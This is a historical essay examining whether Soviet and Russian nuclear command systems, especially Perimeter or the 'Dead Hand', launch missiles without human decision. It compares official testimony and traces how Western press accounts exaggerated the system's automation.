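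The leaders may have used the briefcases in an emergency only once, and even that is doubtful. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a large scientific rocket rising from Norway. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, wrote that the briefcase was used in an emergency for the first time while President Boris Yeltsin conferred with his advisers by telephone. According to Blair (1997), radar crews tracked the rocket for about eight minutes before senior officers concluded that it was heading out to sea. Yeltsin claimed the next day to have used the terminal.

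Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day, and no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it. There is also some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day, for which Podvig cites a 2014 message from Blair. Either way, no account of the incident describes the leaders issuing even the preliminary command.

### From the order to the launch

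The launch order then has to reach the missiles. For most of the Soviet period it passed through command posts at several levels, where officers could notice if something was wrong. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty rocket forces command centres. Officers at all but one recognised the error and did not carry out the order. The remaining centre, at a division, put its unit on alert.

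This is good but limited evidence that human relays filter mistakes. The message was an order to raise readiness, not to fire. On Podvig's account, a false launch order sent in peacetime would also have reached forces that were physically unable to execute it. Officers who doubt a false order might also doubt a genuine one, which is one reason a military command might want fewer officers relaying orders.

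The newer command systems reduce their number by sending orders straight to the launchers, but it is hard to establish when this became possible. In 2011, Russian reports said the fourth generation could do it. In 2015, Interfax described it as a feature of the planned fifth generation, whose orders would reach "launch systems" even under nuclear attack and electronic jamming. In 2019, Ryabikhin still wrote about it in the future tense. The ability may have arrived in stages, or each announcement may have described the same long-running programme.

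Ryabikhin adds that "such operation" is unavailable for older missiles of the R-36 and UR-100 types. The phrase could refer to direct orders or to the in-flight targeting mentioned in his previous sentence. He more likely means targeting, because a missile of the R-36 family had responded to a remote launch signal decades earlier.

That earlier launch explains a remark by Blair that can easily mislead. In October 1993, a New York Times news report on his research paraphrased him as saying that, contrary to some Western beliefs, many Russian missiles in silos and on mobile launchers could be "fired automatically". Blair described the evidence in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), an opinion article for the same newspaper. The article drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the equipment and with American officials who corroborated key details.

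On 13 November 1984 the Soviet General Staff ran an exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The staff activated a special radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order from space to an SS-18 (NATO's name for a missile of the R-36 family) in a silo in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 launched towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart.

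The Independent, reporting on Blair's article at the time, wrote that the SS-18 had been "fired by remote control". This is much clearer than "fired automatically", and it is what Blair meant. A missile could receive a coded signal and launch "without any participation by local crews". That makes the launch stage automatic in the Russian sense, whether a person or a machine sent the signal.

Blair's article makes it hard to tell which steps run without people because it uses "automatically" for different stages. He wrote that the system would launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders died, where the word describes the decision to launch. He also wrote that the communications rockets launch "automatically by radio command", where it means remote control. According to Blair, only a small team had to be present at the radio station, and the rest of the apparatus was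 "totally automated". A Soviet engineer would have counted the team as part of an automated system and called the rest of the apparatus automatic.

The test demonstrated remote launch of only one SS-18, so it does not by itself support the newspaper's "many". The claim that the same equipment worked for the other modern types, including missiles on trucks, rests on Blair's interviews. Ryabikhin gives some independent support from the Russian side. He writes that the rocket forces can guarantee a retaliatory launch even after an attack has killed the missile units' personnel, which would be impossible if every missile needed a living crew.

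It is less certain how much crews do in an ordinary launch, when the main system is intact. Podvig follows the chain as far as the launch order but doesn't describe how a crew would execute it. Orders sent straight to "launch systems" could go to officers at a launcher or to equipment that starts the missile without them. Ryabikhin counts almost 6,000 officers on duty at the rocket forces' combat posts. So large a number suggests that they have some part in launches, though they also keep missiles ready and send reports. The safest conclusion is that Russia has kept its crews even though it has had missiles that can fire without a local crew since at least 1984.

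### When "automated" makes the machine sound too small

The evidence indicates that people control the launch decision in the main chain. But a computer classifies the attack in the warning that prompts this decision, and at least some alarms go up the chain before anyone has judged them. English readers who learn that the Russian systems are "only" automated may miss this and conclude that people control every important step.

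Retellings of the Petrov story are the clearest Western examples of this mistake. An article in the National Security Archive's collection says it was Petrov's job to alert his superiors so that they could launch an immediate counter-strike, and quotes him as saying, "All I had to do was reach for the phone". This makes the Soviet warning depend on his phone call, but on Podvig's account the equipment had already sent it. The article also understates human control over the decision to launch, because it leaves out the preliminary command and the wait for explosions.

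Chatham House, the London research institute, gives a more careful account, in which Petrov relays the information to his superiors as a false alarm. It correctly names the preliminary command as the step that might have followed. But "relay" still suggests that the information reached them through him. The episode is less reassuring if the alarm was sent without needing his consent, because then he could not have stopped it, only added his opinion and hoped that someone above him listened.

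There are few other clear examples. The New York Times, paraphrasing Blair, did not identify who held the "Western beliefs" that his remark contradicted. In his own article, Blair disputed a different belief, that the Russian and American armed forces can't physically launch a nuclear attack without codes from their presidents. He argued that the military in both countries held all the necessary codes. People who thought otherwise were underestimating the power of generals, a mistake unrelated to machines.

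At least one newspaper also dropped the remark about missiles firing automatically without crews, which a tracked missile test supported. The Roanoke Times (1993) printed a shortened version of the New York Times report on 9 October and left the remark out, probably to save space. It kept the more disputed suggestion that, for the first time in the nuclear age, a machine might stand ready to "press the button", which some American intelligence officials doubted.

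Dmitry Stefanovich, a Moscow specialist on strategic weapons, expects humans to continue assessing the situation, making decisions and using the weapons. But he warns that officers may come to form their views solely from a machine's conclusions. He calls this prospect "much more threatening", apparently by comparison with a fully automated retaliatory strike, which he considers technically feasible. If officers relied on the machine this way, describing the system as under human control would be formally correct but would understate the machine's role, because they would be approving an assessment they had no independent means of checking.

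Soviet operators had some protection against this because their equipment failed so often that they distrusted it. Podvig counts this low reliability among the factors that reduced the danger of false alarms, because officers tended to read ambiguous signals as malfunctions and to consider the wider political situation before believing a warning. Ryabikhin expects warnings to become more reliable as the algorithms improve. That should reduce false alarms, but operators who have seen hardly any will have less reason to question the next one.

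Russian doctrine now also allows a response that would rely more on machine data. In the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" about the launch of ballistic missiles against it or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig reads these passages as clearly indicating the possibility of launch on warning, though he suspects that they may serve mainly to keep an attacker guessing. If Russia did launch on warning, the president and his advisers would still make the decision, but they would make it before any explosion had confirmed the attack, relying on data from satellites, radars and software.

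## Does Perimeter launch missiles without people?

Perimeter is a backup in case an attack kills the leaders, or cuts them off from the forces, before they order a launch. David Hoffman, the American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear this kind of "decapitation" in the late 1970s. By then the Soviet Union had deployed its SS-20 missiles, and NATO was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. If the leaders were dead, somebody or something else would have to give the order to retaliate.

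In the best-supported account, a crew in a protected bunker would give the launch order after equipment had checked that the conditions for doing so were met. One senior officer of the rocket forces described a version in which no one in a bunker makes that decision. Other Soviet insiders contradicted him, and their evidence is stronger, but nearly all of it is oral testimony about the 1980s.

### The sequence Yarynich described

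The fullest public description of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped develop it. Podvig uses Yarynich's 2003 book for the launch procedure. In 2009, Yarynich explained the system to a *Wired* journalist. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) presents it as a chain of if-then conditions. The table classifies each step in that chain by the Russian definitions.

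| Step | Who or what does it | Russian category |
|---|---|---|
| A senior official switches the system on in a crisis | A person, using equipment | Automated |
| Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions | Equipment | Automatic |
| The system works out whether a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet territory | Equipment | Automatic |
| If so, it checks whether its links to the General Staff's war room still work | Equipment | Automatic |
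| If the links work and no further sign of attack appears for a while, it shuts down | Equipment | Automatic |
| If the links are dead, it passes launch authority to the crew of the bunker | Equipment | Automatic |
| The crew decides whether to send the command rockets | People, relying on what the equipment reports | Automated |
| The command rockets take off and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles | The crew starts this and equipment does the rest | Automated, then automatic |

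On this account, Perimeter as a whole is automated, because the bunker crew are part of it. Several steps in the middle are automatic, and they determine whether the crew gets the chance to decide whether to launch.

As Yarynich describes it, Perimeter delegates launch authority to officers, and the machine establishes when that delegation takes effect. Thompson's article doesn't explain what "passing authority" means physically. The equipment might unlock launch controls that the crew could not use before, or it might only signal that an order the crew already holds has come into force. In the second case, only the crew's discipline would prevent an early launch.

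One of the automatic steps makes a launch less likely. If the link to the General Staff's war room survives and the sensors detect nothing more for a period that Thompson puts at probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system switches itself off, on the assumption that officials are still alive to order a counterattack. An earthquake alone could not set off this version of Perimeter, because someone would have to have switched the system on, the readings would have to look like a nuclear explosion, and the link to the war room would have to be dead.

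The number of explosions needed is less clear. Thompson writes of a single nuclear weapon hitting Soviet soil, while a General Staff officer whose testimony is discussed below spoke of seismic signs of a "massive hit". Podvig thinks living leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against one explosion. If one explosion was enough for Perimeter, a stray warhead and a broken cable could have given a bunker crew authority to start a war that their superiors, alive but unable to reach them, would have preferred to avoid.

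Yarynich also argued, plausibly, that Perimeter reduced the pressure on leaders to launch at once on an uncertain warning for fear that they might never get another chance. A leader could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he was dead within minutes. Switching Perimeter on may be the same as issuing the preliminary command that Podvig describes, or it may accompany that command.

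Hoffman describes three duty officers in a deep underground bunker shaped like a globe. If the leader has switched the system on and the Kremlin is gone, they have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. He says the Soviets had once drawn up a fully automatic design and found it crazy. Podvig also holds that the system needs, and has always needed, a further human act before it can launch anything.

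The number of officers is uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, took Thompson's article to mean a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. The article refers to whoever was manning the system at that moment, which could mean one person or several. If there were three officers, one might object to a launch, but no public source shows whether all three had to agree.

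Thompson, Hoffman and Podvig all say that a person makes the final decision to launch. But all three drew on Yarynich, so their agreement mostly shows that he told his story consistently. He was well placed to know, and he had little reason to invent a human crew, but his account is worth comparing with what other Soviet officials said before his book appeared.

### Four witnesses

Those officials spoke to BDM Federal, an American defence contractor that the Pentagon had hired to study Soviet strategy. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) printed the interviews in English. Four of the interviewees discussed a system that they or their questioner called *Mertvaya Ruka*, "Dead Hand".

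| Witness | Position in Soviet times | What he said | Language and English record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 10 December 1992 | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors would launch the command rockets and nobody had to push a button, but the system was off outside a crisis | Russian; Ellis Mishulovich prepared the English summary from notes |
| Andrian Danilevich, 14 December 1992 | General Staff officer and adviser on strategy | The Soviets considered an automatic system and rejected it as too dangerous | Russian; from an audio tape, with no translator named |
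| Vitalii Katayev, 1993 | Adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department | The system worked by the early 1980s, but someone had to activate it by hand in a crisis | Very probably Russian; translator unknown |
| Viktor Surikov, 11 September 1993 | Deputy director of a leading missile research institute | His team designed a sensor trigger, and the chief of the General Staff turned it down | Russian; John Hines wrote the English summary from notes |

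Hines interviewed Korobushin, Danilevich and Surikov himself. He had trained as a Soviet specialist in the US Army and knew Russian. He mentions his Russian in the preface to his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), which is based on the same interviews. So the English comes from people who understood the subject. But only Danilevich's record is based on a tape. The summaries of the other two interviews are English versions of written notes, so it is impossible to tell whether Korobushin said *avtomaticheski* ("automatically") or something looser.

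Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, told Hines that a system was in place "right now" that would automatically launch all the remaining missiles even if every command centre and every leader was gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it. Several command rockets would then go into orbit and send launch codes to the missiles. He added that there was therefore no need for anyone to push a button, so he was describing a launch without people, whichever adverb he used for "automatically".

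Hines asked whether something like an earthquake could trigger the system by accident. Korobushin answered that the system was off and that someone would switch it on only in a crisis. He did not mention a crew that would check the readings, which would have been the obvious answer if there was one. By the Russian definitions, the system he described is automatic, like the thermostat, once someone switches it on.

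Korobushin had a reason to make the system sound unstoppable. Hines had just asked him about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy from 1980 that many took as a plan to target the Soviet leadership early in a war. Korobushin replied that it "would have been futile" and offered the Dead Hand as proof, an argument that would have been weaker if he had mentioned a crew that might hesitate. The English summary also shifts from "we have a system" to what "would have" triggered it. This may only be because Mishulovich was working from notes, but it could also be because Korobushin was describing a design that he knew well and that nobody had finished.

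### What Danilevich rejected

Four days later Hines asked Danilevich about the same description. Hines considered him perhaps the most credible authority on the General Staff's strategic thinking. Hines and colleagues print the exchange at length, and the exchange is less clear than later summaries suggest.

Danilevich said the Soviets first worked on making unauthorised launches impossible, then on guaranteeing that the missiles would launch when leaders wanted them to. They built several redundant channels for transmitting commands, then added a system that used missiles to transmit them. In the event of a hit, he said, "a missile was launched", and it gave a signal for the automatic use of the remaining weapons. This happened only after seismic activity had indicated a massive strike.

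The English passive leaves out who or what launched the missile. Hines noticed this and pointed out that someone had to push a button to launch the rocket in the American equivalent, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Danilevich answered, "Yes, that's right." He could have been confirming that his own system worked the same way, or only agreeing about the American one. His next sentence also leaves out who or what launches the missile.

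Hines then asked about systems that would guarantee retaliation after the leadership had died. Danilevich called them a dangerous business, because "automation is automation". He said that both sides had had such ideas, but that the Soviets rejected them and did not develop them in practice because an automatic system could cause an accidental nuclear war. The tape is hard to hear at the most important point, where the English text reads "[unclear-not being realized?]", but his statement a few lines later is clear enough.

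A little further on, he listed the places from which a launch order could come: the General Staff, the central command posts of several services, and "finally" a "system of automatic missiles". The "automatic missiles" are probably the command rockets, which transmit their orders automatically once they are in flight. This is consistent with his earlier statement, in which he was probably rejecting a device that would launch those rockets without a person.

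Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, introduce the interviews for the National Security Archive and quote the BDM study's simpler version, in which the Soviets explored such systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted their development. This summarizes his conclusion fairly but omits the ambiguous exchange about the button, which bears most directly on whether a person launches the rockets.

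Danilevich had another reason for thinking the question out of date. He said that modern early warning and missiles ready in seconds gave leaders time to gather a quorum of decision makers, whereas earlier they would have had only one or two minutes to decide. When Hines suggested that a system which leaders could turn on and off might still help to defend the country, Danilevich talked about mobile missiles and submarines and did not say whether such a system existed.

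### Surikov's rejected design

Surikov's testimony is the most damaging to Korobushin's. He told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the Dead Hand, including the seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He briefed his institute's director, Iurii Mozzhorin, and Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary in charge of military industry, and both approved. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected the design, and Surikov said the trigger mechanism "was never realized".

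Surikov added that Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Hines and colleagues note in brackets that Korobushin had "revealed" the system to Hines months before. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the same automatic trigger that he told the Americans the Soviet Union had.

There are good reasons to prefer Surikov's account. Engineers do not usually claim that their own work came to nothing, and he named the people who approved the design and the people who rejected it. The dates also fit. Hines infers that Akhromeev made the decision as chief of the General Staff, a post he took up in September 1984, and the usual date for Perimeter's entry into service is January 1985. By then, test launches of the command rocket had been under way for about five years. Rejecting the sensor trigger that late would have left the army with working rockets that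 people had to launch, which is close to what Yarynich described.

Yarynich's version, however, includes the sensors. If both men were right, Akhromeev kept the sensors but refused to connect them directly to the command rockets, and their readings went to a crew. This is an inference, but it also fits Danilevich's account, in which the system waited for seismic signs of an attack.

The November 1984 test launch doesn't help determine which version is correct, because the General Staff started the sequence itself, without relying on sensors to detect an attack.

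### Katayev and the two meanings of "manual"

Katayev's account seems at first to fall between the others. He said the Dead Hand was definitely working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Someone would activate it by hand during a crisis, and sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation or atmospheric density would then trigger it.

"Manual activation" could mean that a person switches the system on before an attack or that a person launches the rockets after it. If Katayev meant switching it on, he agreed with Korobushin about how the system worked and differed only in not wanting to call it automatic. He agreed with Yarynich only if he meant that somebody had to launch the rockets by hand. The mention of triggering sensors makes the first reading more likely.

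He also described the Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command missiles; the other was manual. Surikov similarly used the name for the trigger mechanism. Thompson, however, gives "Dead Hand" as another name for Perimeter as a whole, and Danilevich told Hines that the Soviets had called their system something different. The claims that the Dead Hand never existed and that Perimeter is in service can therefore both be true, since the first may refer to a sensor trigger and the second certainly refers to the command missiles.

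None of the four witnesses denied that the command rockets existed. They disagreed about what would launch them. This disagreement is smaller than the labels "operational" and "rejected" suggest, but the question of human control depends on it.

If the system entered service in January 1985, Katayev can't be right that it was definitely working in the early 1980s, unless he meant a test version or some part of it. He also had a broad idea of what counted as a crisis. During Korobushin's interview, he remarked that the party's defence department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. A rule that leaders switch the system on only in a crisis is not very reassuring if officials could consider several years in a row to be one.

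### How far to trust the interviews

Hines and his colleagues tried to question witnesses alone so that they would not influence each other, but admitted that this sometimes failed. The Korobushin interview took place in Katayev's office, and Katayev joined in. Katayev and Surikov also helped Hines arrange several of the other interviews. Their involvement would matter more if the witnesses had agreed, but Surikov contradicted Korobushin, so any pressure towards a common story evidently didn't work on him.

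Secrecy within the Soviet system could explain some of the conflict. Korobushin and Danilevich also disagreed about limited nuclear strikes. Korobushin insisted that the Soviets had never considered them, even in theory, and that he knew this because he had taken part in all the nuclear exercises. Danilevich said that the General Staff had designed several options, including one that sent six missiles to Europe and two to the United States. When Hines confronted Danilevich with the contradiction in December 1994, he said that the General Staff did not normally involve the rocket forces in this kind of planning.

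Both men may have been honest here, and the one at the General Staff was better informed. That explanation works less well for the Dead Hand. Korobushin was in charge of control systems and should have known whether his own service, the rocket forces, had an automatic trigger. It seems more likely that he exaggerated, or that Mishulovich's notes left out a qualification, than that he was mistaken.

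Hines spoke to Danilevich again in 1994 to go over points on which the witnesses disagreed, but the record of that conversation doesn't mention the Dead Hand. Danilevich died the following June. Akhromeev had died in 1991, before any of the four gave this testimony, so nobody could ask him what he had refused or why.

### Would the crew really decide?

Even if Yarynich was right that a crew has to act before the command rockets can fly, the crew may not have much of a choice. Perimeter would be an automated system whether officers were free to judge if retaliation still made sense or had orders to launch as soon as the equipment indicated that the conditions were met.

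Hoffman's account supports the view that the person on duty has real discretion. The leader who switches the system on doesn't know whether missiles are coming, so he in effect leaves the decision to somebody else. Thompson suggests that this person could be a minister sent to the bunker during the crisis or a junior officer just out of the academy. A minister might feel entitled to consider the future of what was left of the country, while a junior officer would be more likely to look for the instruction that covered the situation.

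The system's purpose, however, is a reason to give the crew little discretion. On Yarynich's argument, Perimeter calms a nervous leader only if he believes that retaliation will follow his death. The more freedom he leaves the crew, the less certain that retaliation becomes. If the crew's instructions allowed them to reconsider the whole policy of retaliation, the leader might feel that he had to launch while he still could, and the system would have failed at the job Yarynich praised it for.

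But planners who wanted pure certainty could have adopted Surikov's trigger, and by his account they rejected it. Presumably they wanted people there to catch something a machine would miss. The crew may therefore have had discretion to question whether the readings were real, but not whether the Soviet Union should strike back. This is a guess, though it fits other cases in which Soviet officers questioned a warning without rejecting Soviet nuclear strategy. Petrov doubted his computer, and officers at the command centres that received a false alert in the mid-1970s recognised it as an error.

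Even this would have been much harder for the bunker crew. Petrov had a second source to check and officers above him who could correct a mistake, but Perimeter hands over authority only when the link to the General Staff is dead. The crew would know that a senior official had thought the danger serious enough to switch the system on, that the sensors indicated a nuclear explosion, and that nobody was answering. It would be hard to check any of this from a deep shelter. They might have had other radio links, or felt the ground shake, but no public source lists what they could see or whom they could call.

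The same facts would also point to an attack if a nuclear weapon exploded by accident during a crisis and damaged communications. A careful crew would see nearly the same evidence as a careless one, but could choose to wait. One of the most important unknowns about the system is whether the crew's instructions allowed them to wait, and for how long.

Even a crew with no permission to refuse could disobey, and a rocket that needs a person to launch it would then stay in its silo. With Korobushin's machine, nobody could stop the launch. But the crew is a weaker safeguard than the phrase "the crew decides" suggests. If they had trained to act on a fixed set of indications, the official who switched the system on would have made most of the decision for them, before he knew whether an attack had taken place.

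After the crew has acted, people have very little left to do. Thompson writes that at that point "the machines will have taken over the war". The command rockets transmit launch orders, and missiles that can be launched remotely fire when they receive them, whether or not anyone nearby is alive. No public account describes a way to recall the command rockets.

### What Russian officials have said since

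Official Russian statements establish little more than that Perimeter exists. Ryabikhin reports that General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the rocket forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that the system existed and was still on combat duty. The Russian term for combat duty, *boevoe dezhurstvo*, covers crews and equipment that stand ready to carry out their task. It suggests that people are on watch, but it doesn't show whether the sensors are switched on or what those people would do if the sensors reacted.

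Karakaev's remark is therefore compatible with Korobushin's statement that the system was off in peacetime, because a system can be on duty, with its crew ready, without being switched on. ABC News' 2009 report on Thompson's article, *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, likewise describes the system as still in place but on lower alert.

In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of the rocket forces' main staff, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. His warning was about whether the system would still work, so it isn't evidence of who would send the order.

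The Defence Ministry's website comes closest to describing the human role. According to Ryabikhin, it dates Perimeter's introduction to 1986, and he calls the system an "automated complex" for managing a massive retaliatory strike. He wrote in English and doesn't quote the Russian. If the ministry's adjective was *avtomatizirovannyy*, it would fit Yarynich's crew, but the term is broad enough to fit many other arrangements. The ministry has called missile detection "fully automatic", so it doesn't avoid the stronger word on principle.

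Ryabikhin writes that Perimeter's characteristics are unknown, and that most of what circulates about it comes from rumours in the Western media, including an unconfirmed claim about artificial intelligence. When he describes the launch, he writes that "Russia" concludes that an attack has occurred and decides to retaliate. Like Danilevich, he does not specify who or what makes that decision.

The design could also have changed. Yarynich, Surikov and the others described a Soviet system, and the command rocket they knew was a modified 1970s missile. Russia must have replaced it by now or kept it in service far beyond its normal life. New rockets could have come with new sensors and computers, and engineers could have changed the crew's role at the same time without outsiders noticing.

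One argument against an automatic trigger also weakened for a while. Danilevich thought that good early warning had made such systems pointless, but Ryabikhin notes that by the end of 2014 only three of the old warning satellites were left. Citing a Russian newspaper, he adds that one had malfunctioned and the other two covered their targets for only a few hours a day. A government with poor warning has more reason to rely on a system that works after nuclear warheads have exploded on its territory. That would justify keeping Perimeter in good order, and perhaps widening the conditions for switching it on, but it isn't evidence that anybody removed the crew. Danilevich's other objection, that an automatic trigger could start a war by accident, was as valid in 2014 as in 1992.

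Katayev's remark about two triggers raises the possibility that engineers installed a sensor trigger beside the manual one, and the public evidence can't rule this out. If they did, whether Perimeter needs its crew would depend on how the system was set. The General Staff could keep it for forty years in the mode Yarynich described and still be able to change it quickly. The main reason to think that no such setting exists is Surikov's testimony, which consists of a few sentences in another man's notes.

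## How did Western accounts come to describe a machine that launches by itself?

In the better-supported testimony about Perimeter, a crew stands between the sensors and the command rockets. Many English-language accounts leave the crew out. Several go back, directly or through other writers, to an article Bruce Blair published in the New York Times on 8 October 1993.

### Blair's article

Blair had a detailed sequence in mind when he wrote that thousands of warheads could be "launched automatically" after an attack on the leadership. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message would carry part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff normally withholds to prevent lower units from launching on their own. The bunker could then work without further instructions.

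Devices at the station then check for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. When they detect both, the apparatus "forms an order to launch", including codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Communications rockets at those sites record the instructions and launch by themselves. They fly for about 30 minutes, sending launch signals to the missiles below.

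People are involved at two points in Blair's account. Officers of the General Staff switch the station on, and a "small team" has to be there to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Blair didn't explain what these procedures were or when the team would carry them out. They might have been the last step before the launch order went out, or they might only have got the equipment running beforehand.

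Summaries of Blair's article that leave out the team are therefore incomplete, but even the full article differs from Yarynich's account. Blair wrote that the equipment composes the launch order, while Yarynich described equipment that transfers authority to a crew, who decide whether to send one.

The difference is odd, because Yarynich was one of Blair's sources. In a 2012 obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today, David Hoffman wrote that Yarynich had cautiously given Blair key details about Perimeter in the early 1990s. Blair also interviewed other designers and operators, and some of them may have described a design closer to the sensor trigger that, according to Surikov, Marshal Akhromeev rejected. If so, Blair treated two designs as one, which would explain why the crew in his article has nothing to decide. But "mechanical procedures" could also have been his shorthand for launching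 the rockets.

Blair's comparison with the United States may also have led him toward describing a machine that launches by itself. He argued that the Americans had their own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" but more widely spread launch authority. American commanders had traditionally been able to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. According to Yarynich, the two countries were more alike than Blair's comparison suggested, because the last step in Perimeter also depended on officers who had authority to launch.

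Blair (2014) was still drawing the contrast two decades later, in a piece on the journalist Eric Schlosser's research into American nuclear command. He wrote that delegating launch authority in advance was "anathema" to the centralised Soviet political culture, and that the Soviets had instead built a "dead hand" apparatus that "automated retaliation". A Soviet engineer could have accepted the word "automated", but an English reader who has just learned that the Soviets refused to delegate to officers will assume that they delegated to a machine.

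### The first news reports

The New York Times published a news report on Blair's claims on the same day as his article. In that report, military officials switch on the dead hand, and "the system" then sends the signals to the rockets.

Cornwell (1993), in *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave*, a report for the Independent in London, went further by leaving out the small team and writing that the sensors would "automatically activate" the communications rockets. He also changed the source of the coded instruction from the General Staff to the Kremlin. When he quoted Blair on the rockets, he cut the words "launched automatically by radio command", which had at least indicated that a transmitted order launched them.

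Cornwell then drew his own conclusion from Blair's theory, which was that nobody in Russia would be able to undo an error by one of the sensors. He compared this to *Dr. Strangelove*, the film by Stanley Kubrick. In that Cold War satire, a Soviet doomsday machine detects a nuclear attack and sets off bombs that make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody can stop it.

Blair had not claimed this. He had written that the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know and grew in a crisis. If the team's procedures came after the alarm, its members could have stopped the launch by refusing to carry them out. Cornwell's main error was dropping a qualification and putting a comparison with the film in its place.

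Cornwell did report that other specialists thought Blair's theory unlikely but by no means impossible. As he presented it, they doubted whether the machine existed, so a sceptical reader would have had no reason to wonder whether it had a crew.

### Yarynich's reply

Yarynich answered in the New York Times with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". One later bibliography dates it to 1 February 1993, but that is eight months before the article it answers, so the year is almost certainly an error for 1994.

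A safety catch stops a loaded gun from firing until somebody releases it. Yarynich's later accounts include two human acts that resemble releasing the catch. A senior official has to switch Perimeter on, and the crew has to decide to launch the command rockets. The title also repeats Blair's phrase "doomsday machine", but Yarynich may not have chosen it, because newspaper editors often write the titles of opinion articles.

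His correction had little visible effect on the later articles in Slate, War on the Rocks and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discussed below, none of which mentions him. One reason may be that a Russian officer's description of a safeguard sounded like official reassurance. Reason's *Defense*, an American magazine article from the mid-1990s, complained that nobody could verify Russia's longstanding claim that its firing procedures were just like American ones.

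### "Semi-automatic"

By 2003 Blair had changed his wording. In the Washington Post that year, he described a command post inside Kosvinsky mountain in the Urals as the critical link to a "dead hand" communications network designed to ensure "semi-automatic retaliation to a decapitating strike". Blair's organisation, the Center for Defense Information, published Yarynich's book the same year, so Yarynich probably influenced the change. Blair also had other sources, including senior American officers who in the late 1990s gave him notes and diagrams of the Russian bunkers.

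Ron Rosenbaum, an American journalist, quoted the phrase in Slate in 2007. He had read a much more alarming version that August, in a Times Literary Supplement review of *Doomsday Men* by P. D. Smith, a historian of the nuclear age. The reviewer, Christopher Coker of the London School of Economics, described an "automated communication network" centred on a computer system "similar to the one in Dr. Strangelove", and added that it was still in place.

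Rosenbaum checked Smith's endnotes and found a reference to Blair's 2003 article. Smith had therefore cited a source that used the word "semi-automatic", but the word is missing from the passage Rosenbaum quoted from Coker's review.

Rosenbaum saw that there was "a world of difference" between a semi-automatic device and the one in the film. In his summary of Blair's account, Perimeter would sense a nuclear explosion on Russian territory, then detect that nothing was coming from Moscow, and then give one person inside the mountain the authority and the means to launch the whole arsenal. That person would still have to push the button, so the new wording corrected the claim about who acts. But Blair apparently still expected a launch, since Rosenbaum added that Blair didn't expect the person to "suddenly turn peacenik".

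Rosenbaum included the last human act in the launch process, which Cornwell had dropped. But unlike Cornwell, he didn't mention that leaders first have to switch the system on, and he wondered whether a terrorist bomb could trigger it. In most accounts the system is off outside a crisis, so one bomb on an ordinary day would not trigger it.

Blair's new word, "semi-automatic", happens to suit Yarynich's account quite well, because a semi-automatic rifle reloads itself but fires only when somebody pulls the trigger. But a reader could just as easily take the word to mean a machine that does everything while an officer watches. In his obituary of Yarynich, Hoffman used the similar terms "partially automatic" and "quasi-automatic". He also wrote that a handful of duty officers in buried concrete bunkers might one day have to decide whether to launch a retaliatory strike, so his readers could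 tell that the launch was not left to a machine.

### The film and the headlines

The stronger version continued to circulate. In *the dead hand*, a post on his own website, Smith (2009) wrote of the system: "At its heart was a computer." In his account, the Soviet leadership activates the system when it detects possible incoming missiles, and part of the launch codes is released, as in Blair's 1993 article. The computer then waits "like a spider at the centre of its web" for evidence of an attack.

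Smith found the system "strikingly similar" to the one Dr. Strangelove describes. He was right about the sensors. The film's machine monitors ground shock, atmospheric pressure and radioactivity, and Perimeter's sensors reportedly do much the same. The two systems differ in what happens after the sensors detect an attack. At that stage, according to Yarynich, Perimeter has a human crew. Smith, at least in this passage, treats the two designs as the same.

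Other accounts had headings that were more alarming than their contents. *'Dead Hand' Re-Examines The Cold War Arms Race* (2009), a page for an interview with Hoffman on the website of the American public radio station WRVO, introduces Dead Hand as an "automatic retaliatory system". In the interview, Hoffman described the three duty officers and their decision. Anyone who read only the introduction would have thought Dead Hand was the self-launching design that Hoffman said the Soviets had rejected.

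*Wired* made a similar choice when it put "Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine" in the title of Thompson's article, which describes a crew with launch authority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took its article's title from the line in *Dr. Strangelove* about how pointless it is to keep a doomsday machine secret.

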